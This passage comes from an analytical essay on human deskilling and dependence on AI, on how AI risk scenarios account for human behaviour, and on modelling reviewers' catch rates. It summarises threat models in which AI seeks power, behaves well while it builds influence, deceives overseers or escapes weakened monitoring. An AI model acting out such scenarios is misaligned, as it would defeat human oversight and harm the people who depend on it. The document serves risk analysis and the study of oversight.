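A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after the hospitals removed it. The margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

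Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that explains the difference, the Polish doctors still had the skill but weren't using it.

Two other factors could explain the difference. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A fair test of deskilling needs participants who rely on AI for part of the work.

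*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. That study's result is a warning that should be tested in a proper trial, but forecasters should not treat a drop of 6 percentage points as the usual effect of using AI.

### What pilots remember

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

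The pilots' thinking skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed the flight while the automation was flying. The practical lesson, according to slides from a talk hosted by NASA, is that hand-eye skills last without regular practice once they have been learned well, but recalling procedures and reasoning through them takes regular practice. The slides list skills that pilots never properly learned as a separate problem.

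The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because the researchers tested them at only one point in their careers. It also provides little evidence about pilots who learned to fly with automation from the beginning. Still, the difference between the two types of skill is discouraging for AI oversight, because checking code or a legal argument depends almost entirely on thinking rather than hand-eye skill.

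### Learning a new task with AI

The evidence is stronger for people learning something new, because researchers can randomly choose who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

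The programmers with AI scored about 50% on average, and those without it about 65%. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the second figure as 67% in its summary, but the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner, a time difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people most need when overseeing AI-written code. Programmers without AI had practised this more because they ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience.

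How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns. The 12 who let the AI write or repair most of their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12, who asked about concepts or wanted the code explained, averaged about 69%, slightly more than people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and each pattern included only two to seven people. Programmers who understood Trio better from the start may also have asked better questions.

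The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need to learn Trio for their jobs. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do, but they did not test this.

Their early trials also showed how hard it has become to find a control group. In one, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

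School pupils can also perform better with AI while learning less. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice, and a third with only the usual materials, such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only the usual materials, but 17% lower in a later exam without help.

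The hints largely removed this harm. Pupils who received them scored 127% higher in practice than pupils with only textbooks, but the two groups did about equally well in the exam, where they worked without AI. A manager who sees a trainee work well with AI therefore has little idea how well she would work without it. The trainee may not know either, since PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils' beliefs about how much they had learned did not match their exam results.

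Some pupils had copied wrong answers from the chatbot, so a more accurate model might have done less damage. But a newer paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), reports harm even when the AI had the correct answers. Its experiments tested 1,222 adults on fractions and reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants could ask GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

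In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these last problems, and the control group solved 74%. Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who could not solve enough of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers first screened everyone with an unaided test, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Most AI users in this experiment said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group.

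The AI users had missed some practice, and some seem to have become less willing to make an effort, but 15 minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions. In the second experiment, those who had asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the control group. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so people who could have solved a problem had little reason to keep trying. Repeating the experiment with a bonus for correct answers would show how much of the gap was due to effort.

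### When AI builds skill

AI can also help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, although the difference in learning between the two hint groups could have been due to chance. As in the Turkish schools, the learners had to do part of the work themselves.

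Some workers also keep what they gain from using AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service agents whose software suggested replies during chats. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among new and less skilled workers. When the system broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before its introduction. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, which drew on the habits of the company's best agents.

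Other workers performed well with AI but kept none of the gain when they lost access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data-science tasks with AI but not after it was taken away. The study compared the AI to an exoskeleton. One likely reason for the difference is repetition. Customer-service agents see good answers to similar questions many times a day and have to decide whether to send each one, while the consultants were doing unfamiliar work that they might never do again.

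*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who trained without it. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. Nearly all of the gain that remained after removal disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. AI helped these doctors while they used it, but it did not clearly improve or erode their own skill.

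Skilled people still get better results from AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. An AI model used each transcript to rate how well the user understood the task and whether the session succeeded. Novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, experts succeeded 15% of the time and novices 4%.

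These figures may exaggerate the value of expertise. The model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a user whose session was going badly could look less expert than she was. More importantly, the analysis shows only how useful people's existing skills are, not whether those skills are growing or shrinking. If the pattern is real, it gives people a reason to keep learning, but mainly up to the intermediate level, which brings most of the benefit. An employer who looked only at success rates might see little point in paying for further training, even if only an expert would recognise some dangerous errors.

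### How reliance becomes dependence

An organisation can come to depend on AI through a series of sensible decisions, even if its staff lose no skill. This happens when it takes on more work than they could do without AI. Suppose an insurer has 20 clerks who assess 400 claims a day by hand. With AI they assess 2,000, so the insurer takes on more customers and promises faster decisions. If the AI then fails, the clerks can still assess 400 claims a day, but that is only a fifth of the new workload.

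The insurer may then save money by not replacing clerks who leave. When only ten remain, they can assess 200 claims a day by hand, a tenth of those that arrive. New clerks don't learn the old method because they never need it. Eventually the insurer drops its manual forms and procedures and switches off the old software. Even an experienced clerk can then no longer work without the AI.

Some of these decisions are much easier to undo than others. The insurer could lower its targets in a day if customers accepted the delay, but hiring takes months. Training new assessors could take years, especially if the people who would have taught them have left. Bainbridge was already worried about this in 1983. The automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had learned to run them by hand, and she saw that later generations would not have those skills.

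No published study has followed an organisation through all these steps with AI, but there is evidence for parts of the process. Hiring of young people has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which could leave fewer experienced staff later. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI but also putting their own unwritten knowledge and standards into its instructions. Those instructions could help a newcomer learn the work, but they could also make it easier for a firm to let go of the person who wrote them.

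Organisations sometimes notice that they have lost a fallback and restore it. In 1998 the US Naval Academy announced that it would drop its course in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. Satellite navigation had made the skill seem unnecessary. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 over concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS.

Restoring the course was fairly easy. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, because its students needed it for their licensing exam, so the country still had experienced teachers. The equipment is also simple, and one trained officer can find a ship's position. An insurer or hospital that wanted to do without AI, however, might need to rebuild whole teams and the systems they used. The course also doesn't prove that officers could navigate by the stars in an emergency.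 Proving that would take a test at sea with the GPS switched off.

### Relying on AI for personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use celestial navigation as an example of a skill people can lose without losing power over their lives, since GPS still takes them where they want to go. They are more concerned about people who let a chatbot shape their beliefs, make their moral judgements or decide how they act in personal matters. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the chatbot's messages almost word for word. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

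Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

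These figures mostly count conversations that could have harmed someone's judgement, rather than confirmed harm. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. The classifiers also rated how dependent users seemed, from those who treated the chatbot as one tool among many to those who said they couldn't get through the day without it. A single conversation can show that someone feels dependent, but not whether they made decisions better before they relied on the chatbot.

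Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. Changes in who sends feedback could explain part of that rise. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a problem if developers train chatbots to earn good ratings. Sharma and colleagues allow for another explanation, that many people simply want somebody else to decide.

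## Do AI risk scenarios leave human behaviour out?

Most AI risk scenarios do include human behaviour. In the best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe, people hand more decisions to machines and find it harder to do without them, and in several this causes the catastrophe. But the scenarios don't include measurements of how fast people change in these ways, and their probability estimates are for much larger steps than these changes in behaviour.

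Neglecting changes in human behaviour can make the risk in a scenario look too low or too high. The risk will look too low if the author assumes that people will keep checking AI as carefully as they do today, and too high if the author assumes that nobody will resist or learn from failures.

### Power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises hold.

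| Premise | Probability | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI systems that plan and understand their own position become feasible | 65% | Hardly at all |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Adoption under competition |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | Feedback during training |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Decisions about what to deploy |
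| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Attempts to correct it |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Hardly at all |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Human behaviour matters in four of the six steps, but no figure represents how people's vigilance changes. Carlsmith notes that a person's ratings of an AI system are a good guide to what she wants only while she can monitor and understand it. He worries that the system will become too sophisticated for her to understand, or will deceive her. Her ratings would also become a worse guide if the system stayed the same but she stopped reading its output, as many users of coding agents have. Carlsmith does expect one change in behaviour. People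 could stay involved in long-term work such as running a factory, but competition will plausibly push them to automate it more and more fully.

Human behaviour could change the total through the fifth premise. If people proved good at correcting failures and the premise's probability fell to 20%, the total would be about 2.6%. If complacency and dependence raised the premise's probability to 60%, the total would be about 7.7%.

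Later versions of the argument still focus on the machines. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises largely as claims about what AI systems can do, whether they have goals and whether they seek power. Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk* compares advanced AI to "a second advanced species" that people may be unable to control.

### Correction that works for a while

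People play a much more active part in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to be far better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime and end up suppressing complaints instead of preventing crimes. In his scenario, people notice such problems, choose better measures and restrict the worst practices.

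This works until the whole system becomes too complex for people to correct. Voters push for reform but don't know what to ask for, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning becomes weaker only in comparison with the machines, so this would happen even if people kept all their skills.

Dependence matters more in the second half of Christiano's account, where some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Early on, they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, these systems have less reason to behave well, because they can expect to keep their influence after a collapse. Losing the ability to manage without these systems can therefore change when a misaligned system would turn on people, as well as make an accident worse. Christiano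 thinks staying safe from this would take a large and expensive effort to reduce dependence.

He also describes how good oversight could leave people unprepared. If they quickly fix small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all", and people may never find the will for a larger response. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, is more hopeful in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He expects gradual progress to produce smaller failures first, which would give people time to understand the problem and build institutions. He does not think this is enough by itself, and cites climate change as a danger that people saw coming and still handled badly.

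AI risk scenarios differ on whether people learn from small failures how to prevent large ones. People probably do when the small and large failures have the same cause, such as a badly chosen measure of success. Small failures reveal much less about a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

### Competition that outlasts resistance

Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that the outcome may depend little on what any particular person or institution does. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one member stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

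In his main story, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Those that hold back lose business, so automation spreads until a network of companies can trade and produce without people. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that these companies are working against them, they depend on the network for basic needs and cannot stop it. Production eventually uses up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

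Critch tells the story three times with different details, and institutions adapt in the last version. Some banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand fuller reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter ones either follow or fall behind. When people call for a shutdown, governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

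People change their behaviour throughout this story, but competition cancels every change that would slow automation. The story only requires regulators to fall behind "eventually", and Critch assumes that they will instead of deriving it. He also mentions research on industries where competition raised safety standards or kept them at an intermediate level, and says researchers have not yet worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable. He shows how resistance to automation could fail, but gives little reason to think it must.

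In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with four-fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one of the few probabilities anyone has given for a scenario that involves delegating to AI. It is a personal estimate for the whole scenario, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks any particular change in behaviour is.

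### Fast and slow adoption

"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much faster loss of control. A fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its AI research. Its staff soon understand little of the work and use older models to monitor newer ones. When evidence emerges that the newest model is misaligned, a committee of officials and company leaders must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on and come to depend on the AI's advice, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and people survive, though a small group holds great power.

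The scenario includes human behaviour, since a human choice decides which of its two endings occurs. But oversight fails mainly because the AI becomes faster and more capable than its overseers, and less because they grow careless. The scenario gives figures for the speed of AI research at each stage, but not for how quickly the staff's attention or understanding declines.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make almost the opposite assumption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also from April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. They do not expect alignment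 alone to keep AI safe, and also rely on audits, limited permissions and fail-safes.

Here human behaviour acts as a brake because people adopt AI slowly and move into supervision. The effect of supervision depends on how well they do it. If they do no better than the testers who approved Anthropic's planted command, an economy could employ many more supervisors and still have a high miss rate. Audits and fail-safes make the argument less vulnerable to this problem because they do not depend on somebody reading each request.

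### How gradual disempowerment works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe caused mainly by human behaviour. Companies, governments and individuals keep choosing machines over people, usually for good reasons, and humans lose control as a result, even if no AI system deceives anyone or seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey the law, which limits how badly they can treat people. In their view, this need may matter even more than votes. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

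Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies pay people wages, which people spend on what companies produce. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and ordinary customers have less influence. The economy could then grow quickly while a shrinking share of it produced what people want.

States depend on people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' cooperation less. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders or side with a revolt, but automated forces might not. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, people may no longer understand it well enough to challenge it.

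A hypothetical example shows how a government's incentives could change. Suppose national income is 100, wages make up 60 of it, and the state taxes all income at 30%. The state collects 30, of which 18 comes from wages. If national income then doubles to 200 but wages fall to 20, the state collects 60, of which only 6 comes from wages. It could lose all its taxes on wages and still have 54, far more than the 30 it collected before. Workers, who once paid for most of the state, would have lost that source of bargaining power.

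Culture has also depended on people. Ideas spread from person to person, so an idea that destroyed the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, harmful ideas could survive without human followers, and could spread before people learn to recognise and resist them.

Several pressures encourage people to delegate to AI. Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose to firms that do not. AI systems can be copied cheaply, while a human expert needs years of training, and employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for people that do not apply to machines. Firms also train fewer people, and students avoid certain careers, because they expect AI to take over the work. With fewer skilled people, it becomes easier to replace them with AI, even if the forecast was wrong at first.

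Each institution could in theory keep the others in check, but Kulveit and colleagues think each may also make the others worse. Companies, for example, can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising. The state could protect people from falling wages by paying them an income, but this would give it more power over them, because they would depend more on its goodwill just as it stopped needing their taxes.

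The result could be "relative" disempowerment, in which people are rich but have little say, or "absolute" disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think either could become effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

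Sharma and colleagues, who studied people relying on chatbots for personal decisions, suggest how individual habits could feed into this process. People working with AI will probably compete with people working without it before AI competes on its own. If those who use AI win because they are faster, but let it shape their judgements, a growing share of important work may reflect values that people would not have chosen by themselves.

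The process depends on a large fall in the need for human labour, which has not happened. American employment was still growing in mid-2026, even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. It is also uncertain how much worse institutions would treat people they no longer needed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway is only a mild test, because Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

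### Objections and replies

New technology has usually made people better off, and displaced workers have found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this pattern may not hold for AI, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones. AI could eventually do those too, including any new jobs its spread creates. Their argument is strong if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. If people keep an advantage in some large area, institutions will still need them.

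People might also keep their influence by owning the companies that use AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners can lose their position when the source of wealth changes, but they may not have to. Aristocrats who had bought shares in factories might have done better.

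Another objection is that people could tell well-aligned AI systems to protect human influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every system could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. For example, a company's AI would help the company cut its staff, and a ministry's AI would help the ministry avoid delays. They do suggest AI "delegates" to represent people's interests, but somebody would have to give those delegates real authority when many organisations would gain from ignoring them.

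The objection most relevant to human behaviour is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and treat people as "relatively static onlookers". English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects resistance to AI to grow, and notes that many of the workers it now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

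*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared before this critique but anticipates part of it. The paper argues that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which could keep people from noticing and coordinating. A state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička's claim that people are mere onlookers is therefore too strong. It would fit Christiano and Critch even less well, since both describe attempts at reform. They disagree with him mainly about whether resistance would succeed.

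Whether resistance works could depend on its timing. A strike hurts an employer most while the employer still needs the strikers, and a protest is hardest to suppress while the police are human. People would therefore have most power in the early stages, when the danger is least obvious. A slow process gives them longer to use that power, but may also give them fewer clear moments to act. Jedlička accepts that the effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

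He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that limit AI may become poorer than those that do not. People could then have the least influence in the strongest economies. Jedlička finds "AI 2027" somewhat more realistic on this point, because rivalry between the United States and China is central to it.

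In Jedlička's account, human behaviour can support AI as well as hold it back. People whose jobs depend on AI could form a powerful group that defends it, while those who lose out organise against it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops. Students who avoid a career because of AI and protesters who oppose it are both reacting to a forecast, but their reactions have opposite effects on the risk. Jedlička offers no way to predict which reaction will be stronger, and admits that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

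### Two chapters of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to justifying the claim that AI risk scenarios leave out human behaviour, because it discusses loss of control and changes in human behaviour in separate chapters. The chapter on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine oversight. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI too much, and refers readers to the chapter on human autonomy.

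People still have a role in the first chapter. It names three conditions for losing control: AI systems must have the necessary abilities, tend to use them harmfully, and have the opportunity to do so. Opportunity depends on the permissions people grant and the importance of the systems they connect to AI. The chapter warns that competition may lead people to cut back on safeguards. It also suggests that people who become emotionally attached to AI might try to remove its restrictions, a change in behaviour that would lead directly to a loss of control. Some of the experts it cites dismiss such scenarios because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, but their confidence is justified only if monitoring stays good enough.

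The evidence that monitoring may get worse is in the autonomy chapter, which cites the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates and an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The chapter mentions that weaker decision-making could impair oversight in critical sectors, but calls such wider effects "highly speculative" and says methods to measure them are lacking.

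That caution is reasonable, because an experiment on checking suggestions can't show whether a country is losing control of AI. But treating the subjects separately makes it easy to assess a system's chance of escaping oversight without asking whether the oversight is getting worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar gap. Its examples of early signs to track, such as systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, all describe machines, even though it also warns that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly independent AI.

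### How far the charge holds

| Scenario | What people do as AI spreads | Role of their behaviour | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Adopt AI under pressure, try to correct failures | Driver and brake, with vigilance mostly fixed | Probabilities for six broad steps |
| Christiano | Correct failures, then become dependent | Brake at first, then driver | None |
| Critch | Delegate, while regulators fall behind | Driver | 50% for a whole path, given in 2024 |
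| "AI 2027" | Let AI monitor AI, then race or slow down | Driver or brake, depending on the ending | Speed of AI research |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replace people with AI in most roles | Driver | None, but proposes measures |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adopt slowly, supervise more | Brake | None for supervision |
| Safety Report, loss of control | Choose where AI runs and what it may do | Mostly fixed, sometimes driver | None for behaviour |
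| Safety Report, autonomy | Check less, lose practice | Possible driver | Results of separate studies |

It is wrong to say that AI risk scenarios in general leave human behaviour out. Delegation and dependence are central to the scenarios of Christiano, Critch and Kulveit, and Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends heavily on how people will adapt. The criticism applies more fairly to Carlsmith and to the Safety Report's chapter on loss of control, where people make important decisions but the quality of their oversight hardly changes as they get used to AI.

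The complaint that scenarios underestimate resistance has some merit, though part of the imbalance is deliberate. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how several AI harms could combine into a catastrophe. He assumes that people can still engage with the changes but don't adapt well enough. He focuses on what could go wrong, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail without claiming that it will. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it misleads readers who treat the result as a forecast, because a forecast also has to include how people might prevent the failure.

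The lack of measured rates is a more serious weakness, and it affects optimistic and pessimistic scenarios alike. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart from capable AI through lost jobs to lost autonomy, but doesn't estimate how fast these events would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but this is conceptual shorthand, not a measured quantity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even within military AI. The paper suggests tracking human control over time, because small losses may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority.

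Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws. They also ask at what point lost influence becomes critical, but do not suggest a threshold. Without one, even good measurements would show only the direction of change. A fall in human influence from 0.8 to 0.7 might be harmless, or it might be the last point at which people could reverse it.

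The studies of coding agents, doctors and students measure how people change, but mostly on one task at a time and over minutes or months, while the scenarios cover whole societies over years. Until someone connects the two, evidence about behaviour can do little to confirm or correct the scenarios' probabilities. If every company using AI agents restored careful human review tomorrow, Critch's 50% should fall, but we can't tell from the estimate by how much.

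## How can changing oversight be put into a risk model?

Measurements of how people change can enter a forecast through the catch rate. The formula for expected harm uses one miss rate for the whole year, but a forecaster can let it change and add up the misses period by period:

missed harmful actions = sum over all periods of (harmful actions attempted × miss rate in that period)

The miss rate depends on how long people have been checking, how experienced they are and how much they have to check. Some risk analyses leave this out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI agents within one organisation can fail together, but discusses automation bias and skill loss only near the end.

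### Why the starting level matters

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the share that people blocked fell from about 17% to about 5%, so their miss rate rose from 83% to 95%, a relative increase of about 14%. A check whose catch rate fell from 99% to 90% would lose fewer percentage points, but its miss rate would rise from 1% to 10%, so ten times as many harmful actions would get through.

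Fading attention is therefore a secondary problem for approval prompts, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have missed 83 of every 100 dangerous commands. It matters far more where a safety argument relies on a nearly perfect check, because catching 98% of errors instead of 99% doubles the number missed. Such a small drop is also hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an 80% chance of noticing it would require about 2,300 planted errors before the change and as many after it.

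### Attention, skill and workload

To stop a harmful action, a reviewer has to examine it and then recognise what is wrong:

catch rate = share examined × share recognised when examined

Complacency lowers the first share and deskilling lowers the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer's attention and skill both decline over two years:

| | Examined | Recognised when examined | Caught | Missed |
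|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| Two years later | 40% | 80% | 32% | 68% |
| With only attention restored | 90% | 80% | 72% | 28% |
| With only skill restored | 40% | 90% | 36% | 64% |

Training alone would do little for this reviewer, because she would still not examine most of the harmful actions. Attention also changes much faster than skill. With experience, she may even get better at recognising harmful actions for a while, as she learns what a particular agent tends to get wrong, so her catch rate could rise before it falls.

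*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) measures a reviewer's workload with a coverage ratio, which is the time available for review divided by the time needed to review everything properly. For the reviewer whose daily items rose from 20 to 100, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.2. Below 1, she has to skip items or hurry. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones on average.

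How steeply the catch rate falls depends on the task. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts with planted defects, and limited how many lines of a company's financial statement it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the defects without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At these rates, nine lookups would catch about three defects if spread over nine faulty drafts, but only one if all were used on a single draft. Light checks on everything would therefore catch more defects than thorough checks on a few items, unless the reviewer knew which items to suspect. Each result comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and a human reviewer's results could be quite different.

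Asking people to check more can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a guard that sends some of an agent's actions to a human reviewer and lets the rest through. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action it is sent until the number of reviews exceeds a fixed capacity. After that, each review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 57% got through when it sent every action.

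Turan assumed the shape of this curve and did not fit it to data from real people, so the simulation shows only that such an effect is possible. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer never caught more than 17% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's test, at least 83% would get through, however many actions the guard sent for review.

Nuclear engineers have put human error into risk models for decades. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains a method for estimating how often plant operators fail at a task. The analyst starts with a base error rate, such as 1 in 1,000 for pressing a button or turning a dial, and adjusts it for eight factors. These include stress, experience, task complexity, and the time available compared with the time required, which is much like the coverage ratio.

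Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one cause twice. In a model of AI oversight, a long queue might make a reviewer hurry, but the forecaster should not lower the reviewer's catch rate once for the queue and again for the hurry. Their method also has a separate step for errors that depend on each other, which matters when a person reviews what an automated check lets through. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but only about 5% of those the automated check let through, so the lower figure applies to commands that get past the check.

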